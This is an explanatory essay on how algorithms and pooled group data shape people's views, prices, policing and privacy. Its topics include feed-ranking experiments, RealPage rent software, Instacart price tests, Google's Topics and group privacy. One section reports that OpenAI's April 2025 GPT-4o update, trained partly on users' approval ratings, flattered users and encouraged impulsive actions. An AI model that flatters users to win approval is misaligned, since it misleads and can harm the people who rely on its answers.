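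A reaction to one post may not last. During the 2020 US election, researchers working with Meta switched some Facebook and Instagram users to a chronological feed, which shows the newest posts first. They detected no effect on political attitudes after three months.

Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) suggest in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that turning an algorithm off may be the wrong way to test its influence. In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users to use either the algorithmic or the chronological feed, assigned at random, for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people completed the study. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, turning the algorithm on shifted views on policy and current events by 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Of those switched to the algorithm, 25.2% considered the criminal investigations into Donald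 Trump unacceptable, compared with 19.6% of those who kept the chronological feed. Turning the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who were used to it.

The likely explanation is that the algorithm changed whom people followed. It promoted conservative posts, and people who saw them began to follow conservative activists. They kept following these accounts after leaving the algorithmic feed, so the activists' posts would still appear in a chronological one. The researchers didn't survey people again months later, so they have better evidence that the follows lasted than that the opinions did. They found no effect on party loyalty or affective polarisation (hostility towards supporters of the other party).

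Other researchers have reduced affective polarisation by changing which posts people see. In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024; published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to reorder the X feeds of 1,256 Americans for a week. They used a language model to find posts expressing attitudes such as hatred of the other party or support for political violence. The extension moved these posts down for some people and added more of them for others.

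The day after the experiment, people who had seen fewer hostile posts felt 2.11 degrees warmer towards the other party than a control group, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen more felt 2.48 degrees colder. Piccardi and colleagues compare each change to about three years of the long-term rise in American polarisation. During the week, anger fell by about five points on a 100-point scale among people who saw fewer hostile posts and rose by about five among those who saw more, but the effects on emotions had disappeared by the final survey. About three quarters of participants said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X.

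In *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge*, Stray, Baker and colleagues (2026) ran a longer experiment with 9,386 people on Facebook, Reddit and X. For six months around the 2024 election, a browser extension either applied one of five alternative rankings to a person's feed or left it unchanged. Some rankings promoted posts that showed compassion or careful reasoning, and one added news from reliable sources across the political spectrum.

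Together, the alternatives reduced an index of affective polarisation by 0.027 standard deviations. The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, about as much as it usually widens in two and a half years. The researchers measured this while the new rankings were still running, so nobody knows whether the effect would last after they ended. People also reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms. They spent about 20 seconds a day less on Facebook and about 20 seconds more on X.

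The effect on polarisation could be a fluke. Stray and colleagues tested ten outcomes, and even if the rankings affected none of them, the chance that at least one would pass the usual statistical test could be as high as 40%. The result is more believable because all five rankings moved polarisation in the same direction, and because Piccardi and colleagues had already found a similar effect.

All these experiments leave out one way a ranking could influence people. Clementson (2026), in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, argues that people learn from rankings what kind of post spreads and gradually change what they write. An experiment that reorders the feeds of a few thousand readers barely changes the rewards for writers, because nearly all their audience still uses the old ranking. The full effect of a platform's algorithm could therefore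 be larger than the experiments suggest, but they can't show by how much.

A platform could test how its feed affects behaviour more easily than outsiders can. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) write in *Open Platform Field Experiments* that independent researchers are severely constrained in running experiments on platforms. Stray and colleagues could change feeds only on computers, although most people use social media on their phones. A company can change the feed on every device and compare whole countries.

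### Training a chatbot on users' approval

A company that trains a system on a poor measure of success can also steer people in a direction it never intended. This seems to have happened in April 2025, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then a main model behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), it flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions.

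OpenAI trains its chatbots partly by reinforcement learning. The model writes several answers to a question, reward signals score them for qualities such as accuracy, helpfulness and safety, and training makes answers like the high-scoring ones more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

In an invented example, a user asks a chatbot about a weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 for quality and 0.5 for predicted approval, while a flattering one scores 0.6 and 0.9. If quality makes up 80% of the total, the honest answer scores higher, by 0.74 to 0.66. If the two count equally, the flattering answer scores higher, by 0.75 to 0.65. Training would then push the model towards flattery for everyone, including people who had never pressed either button, and the company wouldn't need to know who had pressed one.

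OpenAI thinks the actual update worked in roughly this way. It initially concluded that several changes had together weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, and that user feedback had probably made the problem worse. OpenAI is best placed to know, but its explanation remains only plausible because it did not publish an experiment that isolated the effect of the feedback buttons.

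The tests before release had the same weakness as the training. OpenAI gave the new version to a small group of users and looked at aggregate measures such as ratings, preferences between answers and patterns of use. The results were good because people liked the new model. Some expert testers said its behaviour felt slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy and relied on the aggregate measures.

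OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. It changed the model's instructions on Sunday night, and on Monday it began restoring the earlier version, which took about a day. In its first statement, quoted in the forum post *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and too little attention to how people's use of the chatbot changes over time. It has since promised to test for sycophancy and to delay releases over such problems even when users' ratings are good.

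An update can also change how persuasive a chatbot is without anyone outside the company noticing. The persuasion experiments included two versions of GPT-4o of roughly the same size, both released before the sycophantic update. The newer version was 3.5 points more persuasive, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 points lower. Hackenburg and colleagues attribute the difference to OpenAI's later training, whose details are not public.

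### Small effects on many people

Most of the average effects in these experiments are small, which is a fair objection to claims that algorithms control people's minds. Nobody would notice if a friend became 1.5 degrees warmer towards the other party. Whether a small average effect matters across millions of people depends on the individual effects that make it up.

The objection is weak for purchases and clicks. Each visitor to the shop either buys something or doesn't, so an average increase of 0.2 percentage points means that at least two in every thousand visitors made a purchase they would not otherwise have made. The effect on those visitors was not small, and the shop earns money from all 200,000 such purchases.

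Changes in opinion are harder to add up. An average shift of 1.5 degrees could mean that everyone moved by 1.5 degrees, or that one person in ten moved by 15 and the rest didn't move. Neither shift necessarily changes what people do. Gauthier and colleagues found a shift in opinions but none in party loyalty, and Stray and colleagues found no effect on support for political violence.

A large audience also multiplies any error in the estimate. Piccardi and colleagues measured a change of 2.11 degrees, with a likely range of 0.15 to 4.06, so the effect on a whole country could be trivial or substantial. If the true effect is zero, as it may have been in the Meta experiment, reaching more people does not increase it.

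Some political effects are nonetheless large enough to matter. The algorithm on X increased the share of people who considered the investigations into Trump unacceptable by 5.5 percentage points, which would be 55,000 people among a million similar users. But this figure applies only to people who had previously used the chronological feed. They made up about a quarter of the participants and may differ from the rest.

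Stray and colleagues also argue that an intervention's duration can make up for the small size of its effect. They cite a review in which other attempts to reduce polarisation moved people by 5.4 degrees on average. Most of those attempts were single sessions with doubtful lasting effects, whereas a platform can apply a new ranking to all its users and leave it running. This is a good argument that the influence would continue, but the effect wouldn't necessarily keep growing, since people may settle at a slightly different level.

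Centralisation matters because separate influences tend to cancel out. If a thousand newspapers with equal readerships each moved their readers' opinions by one degree in a random direction, the average opinion would typically change by only about 0.03 degrees. A single platform with the same readers could move it by the full degree. OpenAI acknowledged in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that one default personality could not suit the 500 million people who used ChatGPT each week. If those people had used a thousand independently designed chatbots, the chatbots would probably not all have become more flattering in the same week, but they might still have drifted that way if every developer had trained on users' approval.

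## Prices, policing and advertising run on group data

Landlords, grocers, police forces and advertisers already use data about groups to make decisions that affect millions of people. The table compares four such systems, none of which needs anyone's name.

| System | Data that goes in | What it computes | Who is affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| RealPage's rent software | Applications, leases, renewals and occupancy from many landlords | A recommended rent for each type of flat | Tenants of the landlords who use it |
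| Instacart's price tests | Sales of the same item at different prices | How a price change affects sales | Shoppers at the shops taking part |
| Crime forecasts by place | Type, place and time of recorded crimes | Where crime is most likely to happen next | Anyone in the places that police patrol more or less |
| Google's FLoC and Topics | Browsing history, sorted inside the browser | Interests that advertisers can see | People who use the browser |

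### Rents set with competitors' data

RealPage is the largest American supplier of software that sets rents for blocks of flats. According to the Department of Justice's *Competitive Impact Statement* (2025), two of its products drew on competing landlords' confidential rental applications, signed leases, renewal offers and occupancy estimates. Much of this data came from the software the landlords use to collect rent and track repairs.

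One RealPage model predicts how likely people are to apply for a flat in a particular building. Two others predict how likely a tenant is to renew a lease, one before the landlord has approved a new rent and one after. The software uses these predictions to estimate supply and demand in the building, then recommends a rent for each type of flat. The models learn from the outcome of each lease, and tenants' names would not improve their predictions.

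The Justice Department and several states sued RealPage in August 2024 under the Sherman Act, the main American competition law, and added six large landlords as defendants in January 2025. They alleged that the landlords had illegally agreed to share sensitive data through RealPage and to use software designed to align their rents. They also accused RealPage of monopolising the market for such software.

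Some features allegedly pushed rents up. The software used competitors' data to calculate a floor and a ceiling for each rent. It would not recommend a rent below the floor, but it could recommend one above the ceiling.

ProPublica reports that, according to prosecutors, one landlord raised rents by more than 25% within 11 months of adopting RealPage's software. RealPage's lawyer said the company's use of data had led to lower rents and fewer empty flats. One landlord's increases can't show whether the software raises rents, because rents may have been rising elsewhere too.

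### Did the software raise rents?

Calder-Wang and Kim (2026), in *Algorithmic Pricing in Multifamily Rentals*, compared buildings whose managers used pricing software with similar ones whose managers didn't, across 50 American metropolitan areas from 2005 to 2019. During the recession of 2008 to 2010, the buildings with software charged lower rents and had fewer empty flats. During the recovery of 2014 to 2016, they charged higher rents and had more empty flats. The lower rents during the recession partly support RealPage's defence, because software that only coordinated rents would not have cut them then.

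Pricing software can respond to the market and still reduce competition. Suppose a building has 100 flats at $2,000 a month, and raising the rent to $2,050 would drive out four tenants. Its monthly income would fall from $200,000 to $196,800, so a landlord acting alone would not raise the rent. But if three of the four tenants moved into empty flats in other buildings that used the same software, those buildings would gain $6,000 a month, and the group would be $2,800 better off. If only one did, the group would lose $1,200.

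If landlords coordinate rents through shared pricing software, rents should be higher where more buildings use the same software. Calder-Wang and Kim found this pattern, along with more empty flats. They found no clear effect from nearby buildings that used a rival product. Rising costs could also explain higher rents and emptier buildings, so the researchers modelled how renters choose homes and tested whether the data fitted better if landlords using the same software maximised their own profit or their joint profit. Joint profit fitted better for the period before RealPage bought its main rival in 2017. For the merged company, the test was inconclusive.

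They estimate that coordination added $25 a month to the average rent in about 4.2 million homes. The paper puts the total at about $1.5 billion a year, although $25 a month across 4.2 million homes comes to $1.26 billion. In slides for a talk, Calder-Wang and Kim (2026) gave $53 a month instead. An earlier White House estimate was $70 a month, or more than $3.8 billion in 2023, according to NLIHC's *White House Council of Economic Advisors Releases Analysis of Costs*.

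Its cause is uncertain too. Calder-Wang and Kim had no access to the software's code and did not look for an actual agreement between landlords. In *Information Sharing vs. Collusive Coordination*, a preliminary draft, Calder-Wang, Igami and colleagues (2026) point out that sharing information can change prices even when companies aren't colluding. They set out a method for telling information sharing from collusion.

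### What the RealPage settlement allows

RealPage agreed to settle with the Justice Department in November 2025. The department's *Proposed Final Judgment* (2025) sets different rules for each use of competitors' confidential data.

| Use of the data | Rule |
|---|---|
| Recommending a rent | Banned, with narrow exceptions |
| Training a model | Allowed if the data is at least 12 months old and does not come from a lease still in force |
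| Training a model on rents | Allowed only for the model that predicts how tenants respond to a renewal offer |
| Distinguishing between places | No finer than a state for the three existing models, and not at all within the country for new ones |
| Showing the data to other landlords | Banned "regardless of form, aggregation, anonymization, or age", with a narrow exception |

As an exception, RealPage may use another owner's data for a new building with no history, but only from a different metropolitan area and only until the building has two years of records.

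The rules on the data's age and geographic scope make sense if the aim is to stop landlords from tracking their rivals. Patterns from last year's leases across a whole state reveal little about what the building across the road charges today. They may still show how large a rent increase tenants will accept, since that probably changes more slowly. RealPage can therefore still learn about tenants from competing landlords' pooled records.

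In this case, the Justice Department objected to competitors pooling confidential information, and deleting every tenant's name would not have answered that objection. Competition law applied to the system because of who shared the data and what they did with it, whether or not anyone could identify a tenant.

Critics think the settlement is too weak because the software may still use publicly advertised rents. Common Dreams quotes Lee Hepner, a lawyer at the American Economic Liberties Project, who argues that fixing prices with public data is still price fixing. The objection is serious because landlords who all follow the same pricing method could move their rents together whatever data it uses. The settlement partly addresses this by restricting the software's design and barring RealPage from rewarding landlords for accepting its recommendations. Under the design rules, if recommendations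 can go above the ceiling, landlords must be able to let them go equally far below the floor.

A federal judge in North Carolina approved the settlement in *United States of America et al v. RealPage, Inc* in May 2026, according to Law360's page on the case. RealPage paid no penalty to the Justice Department and admitted no wrongdoing. A monitor will check its compliance for three years.

WSOC-TV reported after the judge's approval that North Carolina's own case was still active. RealPage has argued that the federal deal leaves the states with nothing to sue over, and a group of states has asked the court to reject that argument, according to Law360's *States Say DOJ's RealPage Deal Doesn't Affect Their Claims*. In June 2026 the judge entered a $7 million settlement between the landlord LivCor and nine states, according to MLex's *LivCor deal with states approved by US judge in RealPage litigation*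 (2026). In July the Justice Department filed a proposed settlement with another landlord, Willow Bridge.

Tenants had also brought class actions against RealPage and about 50 large owners and operators. A federal court in Tennessee has approved settlements worth nearly $360 million, according to a filing of 15 October 2026 described in *Realpage rent-pricing case wraps with nearly $360M to renters* (Strupp, 2026). The settling companies deny wrongdoing. The court had not decided who was right, according to the official settlement website, Angeion Group's *In re RealPage, Inc., Rental Software Antitrust Litigation (No. II)*.

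### Grocery prices tested on shoppers

Instacart is an American company that delivers groceries from other companies' shops. In 2022 it bought Eversight, whose software let shops run A/B tests of prices on Instacart's platform.

Suppose a shop offers a dozen eggs to 1,000 shoppers at $3.99 and to another 1,000 at $4.79. If 400 people buy at the lower price and 360 at the higher one, the shop takes in $1,596 from the first group and $1,724 from the second. It needs only these two totals to learn that it can charge more.

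Groundwork Collaborative's *Same Cart Different Price* (2025) describes an attempt to detect such tests from outside. The progressive advocacy group worked with Consumer Reports and More Perfect Union. In five sessions in September 2025, volunteers opened Instacart at the same time, chose the same shop, put the same 18 to 20 items in their baskets and sent in screenshots of the prices. Of the 437 volunteers, 193 sent records complete and accurate enough to analyse.

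About 74% of the items had more than one price. Eggs at one Safeway in Washington, D.C., had five prices, from $3.99 to $4.79. When an item's price varied, the highest price was on average 13% above the lowest, and the largest gap was 23%. The totals for identical baskets varied by about 7%.

The researchers calculated that a 7% difference could cost a family of four about $1,200 a year. That figure is close to a worst case, because it compares a family that always gets the most expensive basket with one that always gets the cheapest. If Instacart assigned prices at random each time, most of the difference would even out over a year. The researchers looked at each basket only once, so they can't tell whether the same people kept paying more.

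The researchers found no meaningful link between the prices people saw and their age, race, sex or income. This fits Instacart's claim, in a statement announcing the end of the tests, that they were "never based on" personal data, demographics or individual shopping behaviour. But the study had only about 39 usable participants per session, so it could have missed a modest link. Groundwork Collaborative also reports that Instacart can use details such as age, household income and past purchases in its experiments. The study therefore established that prices differed, but not how Instacart decided who saw which price.

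The study came out on 9 December 2025. Eight days later Reuters reported that the Federal Trade Commission, the US consumer protection agency, was investigating Instacart's pricing, though the agency would not confirm this. Instacart ended the tests on 22 December, under public pressure but without a court order. In January 2026 New York's attorney general asked the company about its compliance with a state law on disclosing prices set with personal data. Consumer Reports' *Instacart Stops Pricing Tests on Its Platform Amid Outrage From Customers* describes these events, as well as a separate $60 million settlement between Instacart and the Commission in December 2025 over delivery charges and subscriptions.

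A senator responded to the study with a bill that would ban companies from using personal data to set individual prices. Instacart says its tests used no personal data. If that is true, the bill would not have stopped them.

Instacart still lets shops and food brands test discounts. A shop that gives half its customers 80 cents off a $4.79 box of eggs is again comparing $4.79 with $3.99. Shops can also charge different prices at different branches. Two families who order from the same branch should now see the same price, but it could be the higher of the two prices in an earlier test.

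### Police patrols and recorded crime

Some police forces have used software that forecasts where crime will happen. It divides a city into small squares, scores each one based on past crime reports, and lists squares for officers to patrol. PredPol, an American company later renamed Geolitica, used only the type, place and time of past crimes. These forecasts don't require naming a suspect, and the EU AI Act's ban on certain crime predictions applies to predictions about individuals, not places.

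Police records include only the crimes that officers discover or that someone reports. Officers find more crime where they spend more time, so a forecast that directs patrols can change the data used for the next forecast.

Suppose a city has two districts, North and South, with equal amounts of drug dealing. The police have 20 patrols, and each patrol records about five drug offences a month wherever it goes. In January each district has ten patrols, and by chance North records slightly more offences. Each month the software picks the district with more recorded crime, and the police move two patrols there.

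| Month | Patrols in North | Patrols in South | Offences recorded in North | Offences recorded in South |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| January | 10 | 10 | 52 | 48 |
| February | 12 | 8 | 60 | 40 |
| March | 14 | 6 | 70 | 30 |
| April | 16 | 4 | 80 | 20 |
| May | 18 | 2 | 90 | 10 |

By May, North has nine times as much recorded crime as South, although both still have the same amount of dealing. People in North are far more likely to be stopped or arrested for the same behaviour.

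The loop is weaker if the police divide their patrols in proportion to recorded crime. A 60–40 split in the records would then give North 12 patrols and South 8, which would again record 60 and 40 offences, so the imbalance would persist without growing.

Crimes reported by victims can correct the imbalance, because the number of reports doesn't depend on patrols. Suppose residents of each district also report 50 burglaries a month, and the police divide patrols in proportion to all recorded crime. If North has *p* patrols this month, next month it will have:

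20 × (50 + 5*p*) / 200 = 5 + *p*/2

North's patrols fall from 18 to 14, then 12, then 11, and approach an equal split of 10. But the split becomes equal only if people in both districts report crime equally often. If people in South distrust the police and report only 30 of their 50 burglaries, North will end up with 12.5 patrols on average and South with 7.5. And if the police keep moving two patrols a month to the district with more recorded crime, North will still gain patrols every month, despite the burglary reports.

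Patrols may also deter crime, which would lower North's figures and counteract the feedback loop. The example shows how a loop can arise even when crime rates are equal, but not how strong it is in any real city.

The loop can also make bad forecasts look accurate. In the table, the district that the software picked had 60% of recorded offences in February and 90% in May. An evaluator who used these records would conclude that the software was improving, even though half the dealing was in South throughout. A fairer test would count only crimes that victims report, have officers follow the software on randomly chosen days, and compare the results with those of a simple map of last year's crimes.

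Even without a feedback loop, the same forecast can look good or bad depending on the measure. Suppose a city of 10,000 squares has five burglaries a day, and the software lists 100 squares. A random list would include 1% of the burglaries. Software that was ten times as good would include 10%, or one every two days, but on average 99.5% of the squares on its list would have no burglary that day. The seller could truthfully advertise a tenfold improvement, even though residents of nearly every listed square would see extra patrols on a day with no burglary there.

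### Google's interest groups

Advertisers have long used third-party cookies to follow people across the web. These small files give each browser a unique code, which an advertising company can read on every website where it operates. Google tried to replace the codes with interests that many people share.

Google's first proposal was Federated Learning of Cohorts (FLoC). Each week, the browser would place a person in a cohort of people with similar browsing histories. Advertisers would see only the cohort's number, and Google would merge any cohort that was too small. This was meant to provide a form of *k*-anonymity.

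The weakness was that people change cohorts over time. Jha, Leonardi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Robustness of Topics API to a Re-Identification Attack*, explain that the sequence of someone's cohorts could increasingly identify them. Suppose ten million people are divided at random into 1,000 cohorts every week. About 10,000 people share a cohort in any one week, but only about ten share the same cohorts two weeks in a row, and three weeks are usually enough to single someone out. People's real interests change less than these random cohorts, so identification would take longer.

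Google dropped FLoC in favour of Topics, which Beugin and McDaniel (2023), in *Interest-disclosing Mechanisms for Advertising are Privacy-Exposing (not Preserving)*, describe in detail. It worked in four steps:

1. The browser assigned the websites a person visited to 349 topics, from which Google had removed sensitive ones such as ethnicity.
2. At the end of each week, it stored the person's five most frequent topics.
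3. When a website or advertiser asked, the browser revealed up to three topics, one from each of the previous three weeks.
4. Each time it chose a topic to reveal, there was a 5% chance that it picked one at random from the whole list, so that nobody could be sure a topic was genuine.

The random topics offered little protection over time. The chance that the browser would randomly pick a particular topic in a given week was 0.05/349, or about one in 7,000, and the chance that it would do so twice in 30 weeks was less than one in 100,000. A website could therefore treat any topic that appeared twice as genuine. This would discard some of a person's rarer interests along with the random topics, but it would leave a fairly reliable profile.

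Two websites could then compare their profiles to find the same person. There are about 42 billion ways to choose five topics from 349, so many people could have an unusual combination, although some topics are much more common than others. A match wouldn't by itself reveal a name, but if one of the websites was a shop where Anna Keller had an account, the shop could tell the other website who she was.

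Beugin and McDaniel simulated 250,000 users whose interests stayed stable. Two websites that compared a single observation of each user could re-identify 0.4% of the users. After 15 weeks they could re-identify 57%, and after 30 weeks 75%.

Jha and colleagues found a smaller risk. Their attack correctly re-identified at most 15% to 17% of people in a pool of 1,000 and made wrong matches in fewer than 0.2% of cases, but it could take many weeks. They built their simulated users from the browsing of a few hundred real people and required the two profiles to match exactly. Both results depend on how the researchers modelled people's habits, so neither gives a reliable rate for real users. Jha and colleagues conclude that Topics made re-identification harder but could not prevent it. Beugin and McDaniel argue that websites could track people with stable interests as precisely with Topics as with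 cookies.

Google's own study used real browsing histories from Chrome and found that websites would learn only a limited amount about each user. But Beugin and McDaniel point out that the experiment covered only two weeks and assumed companies would not work together. Both choices excluded the conditions in which their own attack succeeded.

A version of Topics that nobody could use to track people would still have worked for advertisers. Beugin and McDaniel estimate that Topics would have given them at least one of a user's genuine interests about 60% of the time.

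Google had planned to remove third-party cookies from Chrome once it had a replacement, but decided in 2025 to keep them. That October it announced it would retire Topics because few companies had adopted it.

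## Harm to groups and the failure of individual consent

Individual consent, which lets each person decide whether a company can collect their data, protects privacy only partly, because a model learns about people from others who resemble them. People who dislike these systems can refuse, or ask to be paid for their data, but their privacy also depends on choices that strangers make.

### What one refusal achieves

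The shop in the earlier example learned from volunteers that 60% of ill people show a certain shopping pattern. With 3,000 ill volunteers, the standard error of that figure is about 0.9 percentage points. If nine in ten of them had refused to take part, the standard error would have risen to only 2.8 points and the shop could still have flagged much the same customers, so a single refusal would have made no noticeable difference.

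The philosopher Mühlhoff (2022) explains that this kind of matching is possible wherever a large enough group discloses sensitive facts alongside data about its behaviour. A minority who disclose willingly can therefore make it possible to infer the same kinds of facts about everyone else.

Anna would gain more by hiding her own purchases, because the shop would then have nothing to compare with the pattern. But few people can hide everything they buy, and doing so would not protect her from a price the shop sets for all of Vermont.

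### Two sisters and a falling price

Economists use the term "data externality" for the effect that one person's data has on what a company can learn about others. In *Too Much Data*, Acemoglu, Makhdoumi and colleagues (2022) argue that data externalities lower the price of data, because people have less reason to protect information that others have already leaked.

Suppose a company wants to predict how much Anna and her sister Maria will each spend on medicine next year. Without any data, its typical error is $1,000 for each sister. Their spending has a correlation of 0.9. If the company learns Anna's spending, the average squared error, or variance, of its prediction for Maria falls by 81% (0.9 squared is 0.81), and its typical error for her falls from $1,000 to about $436.

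Suppose also that each sister would want $100 to reveal everything about her own spending, and proportionally less to reveal part of it. Once Anna has sold her data, selling Maria's data would reveal only the remaining 19% of Maria's spending, so Maria would accept anything over $19. The same is true of Anna if Maria sells. The company offers each of them $20. The table shows how much Anna gains or loses, counting the payment and her lost privacy.

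| | Maria sells | Maria refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Anna sells | –$80 | –$80 |
| Anna refuses | –$81 | $0 |

The sisters do best if both refuse. But if Anna expects Maria to sell, she should sell too, because if she refuses she will still lose $81 of privacy and earn nothing. The company can get both to sell by paying Anna $101 and then offering Maria $20. Bergemann, Bonatti and Gan (2020) call this tactic "divide and conquer" in *The Economics of Social Data*.

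The company would then pay $121 for information that costs the sisters $200 to reveal. If the information is worth $160 to the company, it gains $39 and the sisters lose $79 between them. Together, the company and the sisters are $40 worse off, although both sisters consented and neither made a mistake.

Acemoglu and colleagues' full model is less extreme because it treats each person's data as a noisy guide to the trait. At a correlation of 0.9, Anna's data removes about 40% of the uncertainty about Maria, and the price of Maria's data falls by 56%. Buying data from both sisters still costs less than buying it from one alone, which is true in this model whenever the correlation exceeds about 0.85. The company would buy the data even if the sisters valued their privacy 2.8 times as much as it valued the information.

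Few traits are correlated this strongly between two people. At a correlation of 0.4, learning about one person removes only 16% of the uncertainty about another, even without noise. Ten people who each have that correlation with Maria and with one another would remove 35%, and adding more such people could never remove more than 40%. Maria's data would then keep most of its value, unless the company could find people who resembled her more closely.

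A market in data can do harm even when correlations are weak. Acemoglu and colleagues imagine two groups of ten people. Those in the first group value their privacy slightly less than the platform values their information, so they always sell. If those in the second group value their privacy five times as much as the platform values their information, the paper's formula shows that a correlation of 0.08 between the groups is enough for the market to do more harm than good. The threshold is low partly because the first group's sales create little value. Competition between platforms does not raise the price of data to a sensible level, and may make matters worse.

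### Why a data broker may prefer anonymous data

Bergemann and colleagues study a broker that buys data from customers and sells it to a shop, which uses it to set prices. They prove that if the customers are statistically alike, the broker earns more by removing their identities.

Let *G* be the share of the variation in customers' willingness to pay that the shop can predict from all the data. Let *G*₋ be the share it can predict for one customer from everyone else's data. In suitable units, the shop gains *G*/4 per customer, and the broker can charge it that amount. The broker has to compensate each customer only for the extra harm that the customer's own data causes, which is 3/8 × (*G* − *G*₋). Its profit per customer is therefore:

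*G*/4 − 3/8 × (*G* − *G*₋) = (3*G*₋ − *G*)/8

Removing identities doesn't change *G*₋, because the shop treats the other customers' data alike when it makes a guess about someone who refused to sell. It does reduce *G*, since the shop can no longer match data to the customer it is serving. The broker's profit rises as a result, because personal details harm customers by $1.50 for every $1 they earn the shop, and the broker has to pay for that harm.

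The next table applies these formulas to 100 customers who know exactly what they would pay. The amounts any two of them would pay have a correlation of 0.6. The units are scaled so that complete knowledge of one customer is worth $25 to the shop.

| | Identified data | Anonymous data |
|---|---|---|
| Shop pays broker | $2,500 | $1,510 |
| Broker pays customers | $1,515 | $30 |
| Broker's profit | $985 | $1,480 |
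| Customers' loss from the shop's prices | $3,750 | $2,265 |
| Customers' loss after payment | $2,235 | $2,235 |

With anonymous data, the shop charges everyone the same price and raises it when demand is high. This harms customers less than personal prices would, but the broker cuts its payments to them by the same amount. The customers are no better off, and the broker keeps the whole benefit of protecting their identities.

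With a million customers, the broker would still pay about $30 in total and make a profit of about $15 million. Bergemann and colleagues prove that as the number of customers grows, each person's payment shrinks towards zero and the total stays below a fixed limit, while the broker's profit keeps growing. Even with the more expensive divide-and-conquer tactic, the broker would pay the million customers less than $450 in total.

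These results assume that the shop uses the data against its customers, but sharing data can also help people, as when drivers' locations warn others about traffic. If customers in different places have different tastes, the broker may reveal where they live, and the shop can then charge each area a different price. Most platforms give users free services instead of money for their data. But the model fits Nielsen, a market research company that pays consumers for data on their browsing and purchases and sells merchants aggregate figures for local markets.

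Some people gain when a company shares data about others. *The Privacy Externality of Disclosing Correlated Data* (Sun, 2026) considers a shop that tells an insurer about one of its customers, Anna. Suppose the insurer can charge $3 or $1 for a policy, and everyone would pay at least $1. The insurer earns more by charging $3 if over a third of people would pay that. If the data about Anna raises its estimate of the share of people like her who would pay $3 from 30% to 35%, it will raise their price to $3. Some of them will pay $2 more and the rest will go without insurance, although none of them had dealt with the shop. If the data lowered the estimate from 35% to 30%, the price would fall to $1 and people like Anna would benefit.

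### Data as a relation between people

Viljoen (2021) argues in *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* that the law wrongly concentrates on the "vertical" relation between a person and the company that collects their data. It largely ignores the "horizontal" relations between that person and everyone else the company can judge by the same data.

Viljoen illustrates this with a hypothetical example of two men, Adam and Ben, who have the same tattoo. The police photograph Adam's tattoo while he is in prison, and a company uses the picture to train software to recognise gang members. The police then use the software to detain Ben. The example is realistic, since the FBI has given 19 companies and research groups access to thousands of pictures of prisoners' tattoos.

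A right to refuse might protect both men, because Adam would probably use it. But in another version, Adam has left the gang, regrets joining it, and uploads the picture himself to help identify other members. His consent is now informed and sincere, and the software does what he hoped, but the police still detain Ben. Better consent forms cannot prevent this, because the company never needs to ask Ben for anything.

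Viljoen accepts that economists can describe the effect on Ben as an externality, but thinks the word is misleading. A factory would get rid of its pollution if it could do so for free, whereas a company that collects data wants to learn about people like Ben. This is a fair point, and it matters in practice because a company will resist any rule that removes the effect on others, since that effect makes the data valuable.

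The harm can also be very unequal. American immigration agencies bought phone location data from the company Venntel and used it to find and arrest suspected undocumented immigrants. The data came from ordinary apps, such as games and weather apps. Millions of people supplied data in the same way, but those with secure legal status faced almost no risk of arrest. Viljoen argues that data collection is wrong when it creates or worsens social inequality, even if the company treats everyone alike when collecting the data. This explains the immigration case well, but it explains less about the harm to the broker's customers, who are all in the same position and all lose.

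### Can a group have privacy of its own?

If Ben has been wronged, the wrong may be to him alone or to the whole group of people with his tattoo. In *Group Privacy*, Taylor, Floridi and van der Sloot (2017) distinguish "their" privacy, which is the sum of the members' privacy, from "its" privacy, which belongs to the group itself. They compare this to a set of objects, which is blue if every object in it is blue but can be heavy even if every object in it is light. In *Big Data and Large Numbers of People*, Floridi defends the second kind of privacy as a right that a group holds as a group, rather than one its members hold separately.

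Taylor and colleagues argue that a group exists only once someone has chosen a property to define it. On the same bus, one analyst may pick out the children and another the retired people. Profiling creates the group, and may violate its privacy at the same moment, even if the members never find out. A sceptic might object that groups are too unstable to have rights, since the passengers on a bus form a different group after every stop and only the individuals persist. For Taylor and colleagues, this objection wrongly assumes that the group exists before anyone chooses the property that defines it.

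That reply explains where groups come from, but not why a group would be wronged as well as its members. An analyst could define a group of everyone born on a Tuesday, but that would not give the group interests of its own. The case for group privacy is more convincing for a community that already exists and cares what others think of it.

### The Havasupai blood samples

The Havasupai are an Indigenous people of the Grand Canyon in Arizona. More than half of them had type 2 diabetes, and they wanted to know why. According to Johns Hopkins Medicine, 400 members gave blood to an Arizona State University diabetes project between 1990 and 1994.

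In 2003 members discovered that researchers had also used the samples to study schizophrenia, migration and inbreeding. The tribe sued in 2004. Stanford Medicine's *Genetic Research & Native Communities* lists the tribe's complaints, including lack of informed consent, unapproved use of data and breach of medical confidentiality. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay $700,000 to 41 members, or about $17,000 each. The settlement also returned the samples and provided funds for a clinic and a school.

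The Independent's *Blood feud in the Grand Canyon* reported that nobody established whether the donors had agreed to the wider research. Therese Markow, the scientist who began the work with the tribe, insisted that she had been "doing good science". Inside Higher Ed reported that university officials denied wrongdoing.

The case shows how research can harm a group without identifying any of its members. Suppose the researchers had deleted every name and reported only that the Havasupai had high rates of inbreeding or a genetic risk of schizophrenia, which carries great stigma among them. The claim would apply as much to members who had never given blood as to those who had. Anonymising the donors would not prevent the harm, because the finding would still name the tribe. Consent from all 400 donors would not prevent it either, since they could not consent on behalf of everyone else.

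The harm was also hard to express in terms of money or injury. The tribe's lawyer, quoted in *Lawsuits over Arizona tribe blood samples settled* (2010), noted that nobody had claimed any physical harm. One member told The Independent that the spirits of donors who had died could not rest until their blood was returned.

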